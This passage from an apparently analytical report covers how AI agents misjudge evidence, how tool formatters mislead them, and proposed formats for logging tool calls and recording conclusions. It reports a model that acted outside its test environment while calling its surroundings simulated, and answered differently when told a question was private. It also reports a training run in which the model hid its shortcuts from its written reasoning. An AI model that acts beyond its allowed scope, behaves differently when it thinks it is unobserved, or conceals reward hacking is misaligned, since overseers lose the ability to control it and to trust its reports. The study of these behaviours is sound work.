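Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When it found several real web domains, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment." Anthropic later showed each tool result from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model and asked whether the result came from a real system.

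| How the model treated the evidence | Share |
|---|---|
| Separate copies, seeing one result at a time: probably real | 79% |
| During the run: clearly recognised as real | 1% |
| During the run: described as part of the simulation | 72% |
| During the run: did not address the question | 27% |

The contrast between 79% and 1% overstates the bias. Anthropic asked the separate copies a direct question, while the model in the run was working on its task. The copies also lacked the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access, and that statement gave the model good reason to expect a simulation at first. As Norman argued about the medical students, a wrong answer doesn't by itself show that someone weighed the evidence badly.

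The results for an unreleased research model are more informative, because Anthropic looked at a period when that model was investigating whether its surroundings were real. The model classified 31% of the evidence as a sign of a real system, while a separate copy classified 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model made the same error 75% of the time, concluding that it was in a simulation.

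However, Mythos 5's mistaken conclusion that the system was simulated may not explain what it did. Anthropic edited the evidence at one point in the run to make it clearer that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, about the same as without the edit. If its belief in a simulation had been driving its actions, weakening that belief should have changed them more. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped the model from continuing by the same route.

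Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started. In another set of replays, the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems the task covered. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", a term that, like "anchoring", describes the pattern but does not identify the mechanism.

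The research model responded more strongly to the content of its reasoning. It backed off in every replay when Anthropic began that reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and in none when the statement was that the environment was simulated. With neither statement, it backed off in 5.5% of replays. This resembles the file-lock experiment, in which replacing the reasoning changed the action.

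The Mythos 5 run also included two compactions. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Early in the run, it said yes in as many as 88% of replies. That figure had dropped to between about 5% and 25% well before the first compaction, fell almost to zero after it, and jumped to about 40% after the second. A summary may therefore reinforce or weaken a conclusion, though two compactions in one run are too few to show that the summaries caused the changes.

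In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to act as they did because they believed they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. The transcript was good evidence that Mythos 5 had written "simulated", but what the model believed was an inference. Mythos 5's answers also varied with the audience, acknowledging possible real-world harm in 27% of replies when Anthropic described the question as private and in 13% otherwise.

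### A role that challenges the leading hypothesis

Some developers try to prevent early commitment by assigning an agent to argue against the leading conclusion. In Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors. One of them, Dr. Challenger, looks for signs of anchoring, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.

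*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on 304 difficult published cases. The system started each case with a short summary and had to ask for any other information. In one case, the panel's first choice was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder. Dr. Challenger pointed out that bone involvement would favour Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder of certain immune cells, but agreed to a cheaper blood test first. The result was normal, and the panel moved Erdheim-Chester disease to the top of its list. The panel might have made the same change after that result without a challenger.

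OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly on its own, with tests and visits costing an average of $7,850. It reached 81.9% at an average of $4,735 when run as the MAI-DxO panel with no budget limit. Only the saving was statistically significant, not the gain in accuracy. Most other models became significantly more accurate as part of the panel.

Nori and colleagues read some of the cases on which the two versions disagreed. They report that o3 alone "seemed to anchor on initial impressions", while the panel more often looked for evidence against its first idea. They credit this to both Dr. Challenger and Dr. Hypothesis, who keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses. In their main example, a patient had drunk hand sanitiser in hospital, and Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a toxin. The researchers did not run the panel without Dr. Challenger, so we cannot tell from the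 results how much that role contributes.

Ablations, experiments that remove or add such a component, have had mixed results in other systems. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses problems by asking questions. Its score fell from 79.2 to 74.0 without the step that challenges its leading explanations. Removing follow-up questions instead lowered the score to 75.0, so the challenge step was not uniquely important. In *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026), adding a debate between an "angel" and a "devil" barely changed accuracy on 1,000 heart cases, from 86.7% to 86.3%.

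Braitsch and colleagues cite a more dramatic result, in which agents acting as devil's advocates helped raise accuracy from 0% to 76% on difficult cases. Because the starting accuracy was 0%, the experiment could not measure the risk of challengers overturning correct diagnoses.

A challenge may help mainly by sending the agent back for more evidence. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* credits its challenge step partly with directing the agent towards evidence that distinguishes between the possible explanations. In *VeriDx* (2026), removing a "closure check" from a diagnostic system mainly weakened its ability to revise diagnoses and plan investigations. The residents' checklist for examining the heart likewise depended on access to the patient. But none of these ablations compared a challenger that could order another test with one that could only argue.

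## What should a tool-call log record?

An agent that goes back for more evidence still depends on what its tools print. That text is a report that a formatter produces from the tool's internal result, and it can omit something the agent needs to know. A useful log therefore records what the tool did as well as what it printed.

### How a tool result can mislead

The archive search that printed "Found 20 document(s)" belongs to a research assistant used by the Pilsudski Institute in New York. Of the archive's 17,807 documents, 4,772 have a date indexed in 1920, but the search tool fetched at most 20, and the formatter printed the number fetched. Although the tool worked as designed, an agent asked how many documents dated from 1920 could not learn about the other 4,752. For 90 years, each searched separately, the archive had more matches than one search could return.

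Jeffries found four kinds of defect in the system's formatters.

| Defect | What the tool did | What the agent read |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Searched only the first million characters of each field in a document | "Searched the FULL text" |
| Completeness | Fetched 20 of 4,772 matching documents | "Found 20 document(s)" |
| Uncertainty | Estimated a page number from the position of a word in the text | "page 8 of 14" |
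| Provenance | Returned a number that identifies a document | The bare number, which could also identify an unrelated page scan |

The scope defect could make a word seem absent when it was there. Fourteen documents had transcripts longer than the limit, and seven of those contained a word that appeared only after it. In one case, the word began 72 characters past the limit. A doctor who listened to only one lung and wrote "both lungs clear" would make the same kind of error.

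The provenance defect had already caused a mistake in real use, when an agent cited a document number as a scan number. All but two of the document numbers were also valid scan numbers, so looking one up as a scan number returned an unrelated page instead of an error. A reviewer caught the uncertainty defect in draft code, so it never reached users. Jeffries recreated it for an experiment.

### What clearer wording changed

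The experiment used 40 cases, ten for each defect. For each case, Jeffries wrote one tool result in two versions, one misleading and one clear. For the 1920 search, the clear version began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents" and added that 4,752 more matched but were not listed. Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each answered a question from each version five times, for a total of 1,200 runs.

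Before the main experiment, Jeffries listed the claims that would count as unsupported in each case. Two models graded the answers, and a person settled their disagreements. The main results exclude eight cases used to refine the grading, so each percentage below is out of 120 answers.

| Defect | Unsupported claims, misleading wording | Unsupported claims, clear wording | Fall in percentage points |
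|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 100% | 8% | 92 |
| Completeness | 62% | 0% | 62 |
| Uncertainty | 100% | 20% | 80 |
| Provenance | 100% | 94% | 6 |

The rate of completeness errors started lower because the grading rules accepted "the search returned 20 documents", an observation about the search, but rejected "the archive contains 20 documents", an inference about the archive. An agent that reported only the observation avoided the error even if it had not detected the limit, but its reader could still draw the wrong conclusion.

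Some uncertainty errors remained because the clear text didn't label every estimate. It labelled "page 8 of 14" as an estimate, but not "archive page 149", which was on the same line and came from the same calculation. Agents sometimes presented the archive page number as definite, so each estimated value probably needs its own label.

The wording also affected models that checked the answers. Jeffries wrote one false answer for each case, such as a claim that the archive contained exactly 20 documents from 1920, and showed it to three models along with the tool's output. For scope, completeness and uncertainty, the checkers accepted the false answer all 90 times with the misleading wording and rejected it all 90 times with the clear wording. For provenance, they accepted it 18 of 30 times with the misleading wording and 14 of 30 times with the clear wording.

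Another test used 46 false answers that agents had written after reading misleading results about scope or completeness. Two checkers judged each answer, with or without the facts the tool had omitted.

| Question put to the checker | Accepted, tool output only | Accepted, with the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking the better question made no difference while the facts were missing. This is a strong reason to log them, because a reviewer with only the misleading text cannot recover them by reading more carefully.

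The percentages do not show how common misleading tool results are. All the cases came from one production system, and Jeffries chose them to trigger its known defects. The tested agents had to answer after seeing one result, whereas a working agent could search again. The tested agents also lacked the production system's instructions, which warned about some of the defects.

The clear wording contained instructions as well as facts. When a search had stopped at the character limit, it included an instruction not to tell the user that the word was absent. Some of the improvement may have come from instructions like this, and the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the facts.

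There is some evidence that other systems have similar defects. Jeffries prompted coding agents to look for misleading formatters in two popular open-source agent systems. In OpenClaw, a tool reported a message as not found when the message was just older than the history the tool had searched. In Hermes, a file search cut long lines at 500 characters without marking the cut.

### Labels that agents ignored

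Clear wording hardly reduced the provenance errors. In those cases the user wanted the number of a page scan, but the tool result contained only a document number and a link, so the correct answer was that it contained no scan number. The clear version labelled the document number by changing "[1064]" to "[doc:1064]", yet only 7 of 120 answers said that the scan number was missing. Agents instead gave the document number, or part of the link, as the scan number.

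This result is a good reason not to rely on a label where a mistake would matter, but it doesn't show that labels are useless. The label "doc:" is very short, while the other clear versions used whole phrases and sometimes instructions. The question also invited the agent to supply a number it did not have.

Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce the difference between kinds of identifier. For example, the scan viewer could reject any number that begins with "doc:", so the agent would get an error instead of an unrelated page. The study did not test this check, but it would work even when the agent overlooks the label.

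### The fields of an entry

The fields below are a proposal, and no study appears to have tested the whole set. Jeffries's experiment supports stating search limits, totals and estimates. The other fields address errors that researchers have found in agents' reports, or follow ordinary record-keeping practice.

| Field | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact call | Filters and limits in a command determine what can come back |
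| Time, and version examined | A result applies to the code or data as it stood at that moment |
| Author | The returned words may come from a program, a person, another model or the agent itself |
| Raw output, or a pointer to a saved copy | The formatter may have left something out |
| Text shown to the agent | Shows whether the agent misread the result or the result misled the agent |
| Exit status | Shows whether the program ended normally or with an error |
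| What the tool searched | A search of part of a file says little about the rest |
| Truncation | Shows whether anything is missing, and which program removed it |
| Total and returned | Twenty documents out of 20 mean something different from 20 out of 4,772 |
| Measured or estimated | Stops a calculated guess from passing as a reading |
| Outcome | Distinguishes "not run" from "ran and found nothing" |

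The exact call can reveal a problem that the output doesn't show. In the earlier "All clean" case, a reader who saw the agent's command would know that its filter could have removed an error message.

A log should record exit status with the same care. When a command passes its output through a filter, many command-line shells return the filter's exit status by default, so the log can show success even though the command failed.

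An empty result is the easiest to misinterpret. Suppose the agent fixing the online shop's tax bug searches for other places where the code applies a discount and finds none. The search may have crashed or covered only one folder. The agent can conclude that there are no other places only if the search covered all the code and used the right terms. The log should therefore record the search terms, which folders the search covered and whether it finished, just as a doctor's note has to distinguish "not examined" from "normal".

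If the log is complete, a missing entry shows that a tool didn't run, but reviewers easily overlook missing entries. When the instructions require a check and the agent finishes without running it, the software could add an entry that reads "not run".

Sometimes nobody has calculated the value a field needs. The archive's keyword search passed its formatter only the documents it had fetched, so the formatter had no total to print. Until a developer adds a step to count all the matches, the field should read "unknown", because a reader could take a blank to mean that nothing was missing.

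The tool or the surrounding software should fill in these fields, not the agent. If the agent itself logged "searched the whole archive", someone would still have to check that claim. Any pointer to the output should lead to a saved copy, since the original web page or database may have changed.

Here is how the entry for the archive search might look. The time and record number are invented.

| Field | Entry |
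|---|---|
| Exact call | date_range_search, from 1920 to 1920 |
| Time and version | 14 September 2026, 10:32:07 UTC; archive index of that date |
| Author | Call: research agent. Returned text: the search tool's formatter |
| Raw output | Saved copy, record 0417 |
| Text shown to the agent | "Found 20 document(s) from 1920-1920", then 20 entries |
| Exit status | Completed without error |
| What the tool searched | The dates indexed for 17,807 documents, not their full text |
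| Truncation | Yes, by the search tool's limit of 20 |
| Total and returned | 4,772 matched, 20 returned |
| Measured or estimated | Both numbers counted |
| Outcome | Ran and found matches |

A reviewer with this entry could see that "the archive contains 20 documents" is false and that the agent had no sign of the other matches. The agent should also receive the total and the truncation notice. If they appear only in the log, a reviewer may catch the mistake, but only after the user has received the wrong answer.

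The entry for a search that found nothing could read "no match in the first 1,000,000 of 1,261,167 characters". The figures come from one of Jeffries's cases, in which the tool never searched the last fifth of the transcript.

### Source records in clinical trials

Drug companies have to satisfy regulators that their clinical trial data are genuine, so the rules for trial records are stricter than those for ordinary notes. ICH, an international body of regulators and drug industry groups, sets the main standard. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) defines source records as original documents or data, or verified copies of them. Source records include doctors' notes, questionnaires that patients fill in, and readings from wearable sensors.

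The guideline lists six qualities that source records should have. Each has a fairly direct equivalent in a tool-call log.

| Source records should be | Equivalent in a tool-call log |
|---|---|
| Attributable | The entry names the program, person or model that produced the text |
| Legible | A reviewer can open and understand the entry |
| Contemporaneous | The software writes the entry when the call happens |
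| Original | The log keeps the raw output, not the agent's retelling |
| Accurate | The logged values match what the tool returned |
| Complete | The entry includes limits, totals and failed runs |

A log that stored only "Found 20 document(s)" could do well on most of this list because it would accurately preserve what the formatter printed at the time, but it would fail on completeness.

The guideline also advises against unnecessary transcription between the source record and the system that collects the data. A formatter performs a kind of transcription, and an agent that summarises the formatted text performs another. The guideline says that those responsible for a trial should validate its computer systems, including automated calculations and the interfaces between systems. Developers who need a formatter could similarly test it with awkward cases, such as a search with more matches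 than the tool can return.

As in ordinary clinical notes, corrections to a source record should leave the original entry visible. Computer systems do this with an audit trail, an automatic history of entries and changes. Staff should not disable the audit trail and should edit it only in rare circumstances, such as when it contains a patient's personal information by mistake. They have to log any such edit too. For agents, this suggests keeping the log where the agent has no permission to change it.

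These rules took effect in the European Union in July 2025, and the American drug regulator, FDA (2025), issued them as final guidance that September. These requirements are not evidence that records kept this way are accurate. Under the European Medicines Agency text, effort should also be in proportion to the risk, so a developer could reasonably keep full entries for tests and searches that support a conclusion, and shorter ones for routine steps such as listing a folder.

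### Subagent reports as testimony

An agent often delegates work to a subagent through a tool call, and the subagent's report comes back as a tool result. A subagent's claim, such as "I reviewed all 50 files", may then appear in the same place in the log as a test program's count, such as "48 passed, 0 failed". A language model wrote the claim, so it can overstate the work done in the same ways as any agent's final report.

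The log should record a subagent's report as a statement attributed to that subagent. "Subagent 2 reported that it had reviewed all 50 files" is an observation about what the main agent received, whereas "Subagent 2 reviewed all 50 files" is a claim about what the subagent did. A reader needs the subagent's own log to check that claim.

The surrounding software can often record a measurement next to the agent's own account. The study of agents that reviewed files included a check of which files' contents had reached an agent, including through its subagents. A log entry with a similar check might look like this invented example.

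| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Author | Subagent 2, a language model |
| Statement | "I reviewed all 50 files." |
| Subagent's own log | Link to record 0932 |
| Files whose text reached the subagent | 41 of 50 |
| Checked by the main agent | No |

Testimony can be right where a measurement is wrong. A subagent that has read the code carefully may notice a bug that no tests cover, and a faulty test can pass when it should fail. But the two need different checks, because a developer can rerun a test, while a subagent may repeat its mistake in different words if she asks it again.

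Keeping the original wording also helps when a claim passes through several agents. In the earlier case of the silent audio player, a reader with both texts in the log could find where the "might" in the delegated assessment was dropped.

Some ordinary tools also return testimony. A tool that fetches a web page may use a language model to summarise it, so the agent reads the model's summary, not the page. The author field should show that a model wrote the text, whatever the tool is called.

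Under the European Medicines Agency text, the doctor who leads a clinical trial site may delegate tasks but keeps ultimate responsibility for them, and should record who received them. How closely the doctor oversees a task should depend on the importance of the data and the risk to patients. By analogy, a main agent that includes a subagent's claim in its own report should still be responsible for that claim.

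### What existing formats record

Several formats for logging agents already exist. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a software package that keeps three kinds of record. Operational records cover calls to the agent's own functions, cognitive records cover its prompts and reasoning text, and contextual records cover its interactions with outside systems such as databases. Every event has an identifier and a precise UTC timestamp. The log is append-only, so new entries never overwrite old ones.

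OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, sets out fields for calls to models and tools in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The two formats only partly cover the proposed fields.

| Field | AgentTrace | OpenTelemetry conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact call | Summary of the arguments | Optional |
| Output | Summary of the result, with row counts for some databases | Optional |
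| Errors | Yes | Yes |
| Tool or subagent | No separate field described | Separate operation names |
| Total against returned | No separate field described | No separate field |
| Measured or estimated | No separate field described | No separate field |

A summary may lose what a reviewer needs. If AgentTrace logged the archive's database query, it might record a row count of 20. A careful reader might notice a limit of 20 in the query and suspect there were more matches, but would not know how many. AlSayyad and colleagues present a design and report no experiment on whether its logs help reviewers find mistakes.

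By default, OpenTelemetry does not record instructions, inputs or outputs, because they can be very large and often contain sensitive information. A default log could show that an agent ran a test tool without an error, but not that the result was "48 passed, 0 failed". For systems in everyday use, where sensitive data or the volume of text is a concern, OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend storing the content elsewhere and logging a reference to it, which is the pointer in the proposed entry.

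The conventions also let developers shorten long messages before storing them. A reader needs to know whether the tool, the formatter or the logging software made the cut, because the agent received the full text only if the logging software made it. Developers could put this information, or the total number of matches, inside the recorded result, but other programs would have no standard field to read it from. The fields may also change. The conventions had the status "Development", and OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* states that they have since moved to their own repository.

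The gaps extend beyond these two formats. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies on recording and analysing what agents do. It finds that logs usually cover individual calls, inputs and outputs well, but are less consistent about an agent's reasoning, the permissions behind its actions, and exchanges between agents. A log may hold detailed records from an agent and its subagent without showing how the two connect, and a reader needs that connection to check what the subagent reported.

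The survey compares logging methods on ten criteria, such as whether they record inputs and results. None covers whether a log shows how much of a result is missing, so a method could score well by storing "Found 20 document(s)" in full.

Three designs in the survey would help with other parts of the problem. AgentSight monitors an agent's network traffic and its effects on the computer from outside the agent's software, so it can capture activity that the software does not log. However, Wang and colleagues note that outside observations are harder to link to a particular step. FOAP uses a language model to convert records into a common format but keeps the raw events. This matches the rule for clinical trials, because a reader can go back to the original if the conversion is wrong. The design by Vispute and colleagues records observation and inference in separate places within each step.

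A system called Watson reconstructs reasoning that was never in the log but might explain an agent's inputs and outputs. The reconstruction may help a developer find a fault, but it is another model's inference, and a log that includes it should label it as one.

### The European Union's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, but this duty does not apply yet. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article does not specify individual fields for most systems. However, logs for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects, must include the start and end of each use, the database searched and the input that led to a match.

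Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that fixes the tax calculation in an online shop probably would not.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. *The EU AI Act Article 12 Deadline Just Moved* (Dumbris, 2026) confirms that the 2027 date covers the logging duty. Article 12's general wording does not mention search limits or missing results, so companies that want those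 logged will have to specify them themselves.

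## How should an agent's conclusions be written down?

An agent's report should show how strong the evidence for each important conclusion is and where to find it. Even a complete log can't do this alone. A log entry may show that 4,772 documents matched a search, but the agent decides what to conclude from that number, and a reader with only the log has to guess which other entries the agent relied on.

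### A format for conclusions

The format proposed below draws on clinical notes and recent agent systems. No study appears to have tested it as a whole.

| Field | What it holds | Evidence for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | One claim, with the version and conditions it covers | Untested |
| Status | Suspected, supported, confirmed or refuted | Untested; adapted from FHIR's codes for diagnoses |
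| Evidence for | Links to log entries | Tested in part, in agents that answer questions about images |
| Evidence against | Links to log entries | Tested with doctors, as part of structured reflection |
| Expected but not seen | What the agent looked for and did not find | Tested with doctors, as part of structured reflection |
| Not checked | What could still prove the conclusion wrong | Untested |

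An agent can count something as missing only if it looked for it. If it restarted the server and found no tables in the database, their absence is evidence that the repair didn't work. If it never restarted the server, it should list the tables as "not checked".

Yang and colleagues similarly propose that a claim of completion should include the version of the work, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and what remains unverified. In their rewrite of the plugin report, they give the 19-millisecond startup time, mention that the plugin ran with a stand-in for the real program, and add that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". They have not tested whether such reports change readers' decisions.

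The status limits how strongly the agent may word its conclusion. Here is how that might work for the agent fixing the online shop's tax bug.

| Status | When to use it | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | No log entry tests the conclusion | "The edit should correct the tax on discounted orders. I have not tested it." |
| Supported | At least one entry favours it, but an important gap or another explanation remains | "The tax function now returns the right figure for a discounted order. I have not checked what the shop charges." |
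| Confirmed | An entry records the claimed result itself, on the current version | "The shop charged the right tax on a test order with a 10% discount code." |
| Refuted | An entry contradicts it | "The shop still charged the wrong tax on a test order, so the edit did not fix the bug." |

The confirmed statement is narrower than "the bug is fixed", which would cover every discount code. The agent could still report the broader claim as supported. Weed had much the same rule for the problem list, that clinicians should claim only as much as they could defend.

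A log entry is evidence for a conclusion only if the entry would have been less likely had the conclusion been false. Bayes' theorem captures this with a ratio, the probability of the entry if the conclusion is true divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. Suppose an agent makes an edit to fix a bug that causes a shop to charge the wrong tax. An agent that expects its repair to work makes the same edit whether or not it is right, so the edit has a ratio of about 1 and barely changes the odds that the bug is fixed. A test order with the correct tax has a much higher ratio, because a shop that still had the bug would probably charge the wrong amount.

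Some conclusions are safe enough to accept without a further check. In one of Yang's cases, an agent reported that installing software packages had created a file listing their exact versions. The file was absent beforehand and the installation succeeded, but nobody looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. In the proposed format, the claim would be marked "supported".

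Causes are harder to confirm because the check has to separate one cause from the others. For the silent audio player, a later workaround bypassed several components at once, and it worked. This showed that the fault was probably somewhere in the bypassed part, but not that it was in the component named in the report.

A status can also go out of date. If the agent edits the code after the test order, "confirmed" applies only to the earlier version. The software could then lower the status to "supported" until someone repeats the test order.

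The agent can suggest a status, but it should not decide alone what goes under "not checked". Smyth and colleagues asked agents to report how they had scoped their reviews, and most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. Software can list the required files whose text never reached the agent. It can also verify that a cited entry exists and is more recent than the last edit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces flag any claim about an outcome that no logged action verified. A person or another model still has to judge whether a cited entry supports the conclusion.

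### The database repair, rewritten

In the database case, the agent described a real edit and then claimed an effect it had not observed. The table below rewrites its account line by line. The record numbers are invented. The last row assumes the edit placed the new calls before the indexers, the parts of the program that query the tables.

| Original | Rewritten | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent added calls to the routine that creates the tables | "I added calls to the routine that creates the tables (record 14)." | Adds a link |
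| "This ensures tables exist" | "The calls should create the missing tables. I have not run the routine or looked in the database." | Turns a stated fact into a suspicion |
| "before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them" | "In the code, the calls come before the two indexers start (record 14)." | Describes the code, not the running program |

The sentence that begins "This ensures tables exist" is the one that had to change.

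The full entry for that conclusion would have changed once the developer restarted the server.

| Field | In the report | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The new calls create the missing tables | Wording unchanged |
| Status | Suspected | Refuted |
| Evidence for | None; record 14 shows the edit, not its effect | None |
| Evidence against | None found | Record 21: the developer reports the same errors. Record 23: the routine's code discards every chunk of its instructions |
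| Expected but not seen | The agent has not looked for anything yet | A start without missing-table errors |
| Not checked | Whether the routine works, whether the tables exist, whether the errors stop | Whether a corrected routine creates the tables |

The agent could then add a second conclusion, that the routine creates no tables because it discards every chunk that begins with a comment. The agent's reading of the code supports this. To confirm it, the agent could change how the routine handles comments, run it again and list the tables.

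A record in this format would have shown the developer that nobody had tested the repair, so the restart was the first test. It would not have revealed the bug. Listing the unchecked items might also have prompted the agent to restart the server itself, although no experiment has shown that it would.

### Passing a conclusion on

Conclusions often outlast the run that produced them. The software may put one into a summary when the conversation grows too long, save it in memory for later sessions, or include it in instructions for another agent. Each copy should keep the conclusion's status and a link to the full entry. For example, the instructions might read, "Suspected, not tested: the new calls create the missing tables (conclusion 1). List the tables before you build on this." Without the status, the other agent might see only "The tables now exist" and start work on a feature that needs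 them.

The link works only if the log is kept as long as the summary. The status should also be a phrase and not just a code, because agents in Jeffries's experiment mostly overlooked the short label "doc:". Where a mistake would be serious, software could block the release of a change that depends on an untested conclusion.

Yang and colleagues recommend that progress records store established results with their evidence and list pending checks separately. They also suggest that anyone making a correction identify the claim being revised, keep whatever was right, and state what remains to be done and which record would confirm it. In the case of the miscounted tasks, correcting the total in conversation was not enough because a saved progress file also contained the wrong number. The agent corrected the file, and the developer later received the new version.

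When an entry is corrected, the original should stay in the log, as in clinical trial records. Any conclusions that relied on the mistaken entry should also be reviewed. If every entry links to its evidence, software can find those conclusions and mark them for review.

Keeping the original in the agent's working prompt is riskier. In the file-lock experiments, a small model made more mistakes when its outdated notes stayed in view. Correcting a fact in the model's reasoning also rarely changed its next action if the old plan remained. It therefore seems sensible to keep every version in the log but give a working agent only the current version and a revised plan.

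### Systems that attempt parts of this

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that links an agent's claims to evidence after the fact. It saves the messages, tool calls and results from a session, and a second model arranges them into a graph. Links in the graph show that an action produced a file, that a test checked a change, or that a result supports a claim. A reader can follow the links from the final claim back to the original records.

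In one demonstration, a coding agent added a function that finds a path through a network. The function's first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and wrote another test. In its final status, the agent mentioned one passing run, but the graph showed which test covered the original behaviour and which covered the safeguard.

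LEDGER keeps observation and inference in separate layers. Ordinary code extracts the saved records, and the second model infers the links. Kim and colleagues warn that these links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible for readers to check. None of the six kinds of link marks evidence against a claim, so a reader looking for contradictions would have to search the records. The paper reports two demonstrations and does not measure whether the graph helps reviewers.

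In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) train an agent to link its statements to evidence as it writes. The agent answers questions about images using tools such as a text reader, a calculator and a search engine. It attaches a record to each sentence of its answer, naming the tool call, the evidence and the relation between the sentence and the evidence. The relation is "quotation" if the sentence repeats the evidence, "compression" if it condenses the evidence, and "inference" if it draws a conclusion from it. Quotations and compressions correspond roughly to observations.

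The final stage of training scores each attempt as follows:

reward = answer correct × all records valid × (base + weight × useful calls ÷ all calls)

The first two terms are either 0 or 1, so a single invented citation reduces the reward to zero even if the answer is right. A call is useful if at least one valid record cites it. If the agent makes three calls and cites two, the last fraction is 2/3.

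All three versions in this table started from the same small model and answered the same 2,550 test questions.

| Training | Correct answers | Tool calls | Traceability accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of tool use | 70.94% | 4,949 | Not applicable |
| Examples with evidence records | 73.56% | 4,034 | 77.53% |
| The same, then training with the reward | 78.23% | 3,486 | 93.61% |

Adding records to the examples came with a modest gain in accuracy. The larger gain came with the reward, but Yu and colleagues report no version in which the final stage of training rewarded only correct answers, so some of that gain may have come from extra practice. The answers averaged only 2.4 sentences, so the results may not carry over to a long coding session. The single category "inference" also doesn't show how strong an inference is.

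Memory systems have begun to separate facts from beliefs too. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides an agent's memory into facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, summaries of people and things, and opinions. Each opinion has a confidence score between 0 and 1 that changes as evidence arrives. On a test of memory over long conversations, one model's accuracy was 39% when it was given the whole conversation and 83.6% when it used the system. The system also searches its memory in several new ways, so the result does not show that separating facts from opinions helped. Latimer and some of the co-authors work for a company, Vectorize.io.

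The separation also depends on a model sorting each statement correctly. One of the paper's examples of a world fact is that Alice works at Google, but if the only source is a conversation, the observation is that someone said she does. An agent's claim that "the tables exist" could enter the memory as a world fact in the same way.

*Belief Memory* (2026) comes closer to the proposed format because each entry holds a conclusion, references to its evidence and a belief score. When compatible evidence arrives, the system combines the two with a rule called noisy-OR, which in its usual form is:

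new belief = 1 − (1 − old belief) × (1 − strength of new evidence)

Suppose a subagent reports that the tables exist, and the memory stores the claim with a belief of 0.6. If the main agent's summary repeats the claim and the system counts that as new evidence of strength 0.6, the belief rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84, though nobody has looked in the database. The formula treats the two statements as independent. A doctor may make the same mistake by counting a patient's history again after a radiologist has already used it. The strength of each piece of evidence is also a model's estimate, which according to the paper is not a calibrated probability. A status with stated requirements is cruder than a score of 0.84, but a reader can check whether the entry meets them.

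### Reasoning that the record does not show

The evidence an agent cites may not be what led it to its conclusion. Research, including Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), has found that a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. Some models can also control what their written reasoning shows, according to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro is especially good at this, but the ability went unnoticed at first because no benchmark for it existed when Google released the model.

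This objection rules out reading the entries as a history of the agent's thinking. Yu and colleagues concede that their records show whether the evidence supports a claim, but do not prove that the model used that evidence. That is enough for many purposes. A doctor may recognise heart failure at a glance and write down the reasons afterwards, and a colleague can still judge whether those reasons are good. Likewise, a developer who wants to know whether the tables exist can check the cited list of tables without knowing how the agent reached its conclusion.

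The format is much less useful for questions about motive, such as why an agent ignored a restriction. It also would not reveal any conclusions the agent never writes down, though the tool-call log would still show what the agent did.

Removing the cited evidence and seeing what changes is a partial test of whether a citation matters. Yu and colleagues did this while preparing their training examples, and discarded any example whose answer and records stayed the same. Developers could replay part of an agent's run without the cited entry, though an unchanged conclusion might only mean that other entries also support it.

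### Training on the record

Once developers reward agents for good records, the agents may learn to write better ones without doing better work. Payment rules gave American doctors a similar reason to document examinations, and observers often could not confirm that those examinations had taken place.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes.

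| Change over the course of training | Result |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

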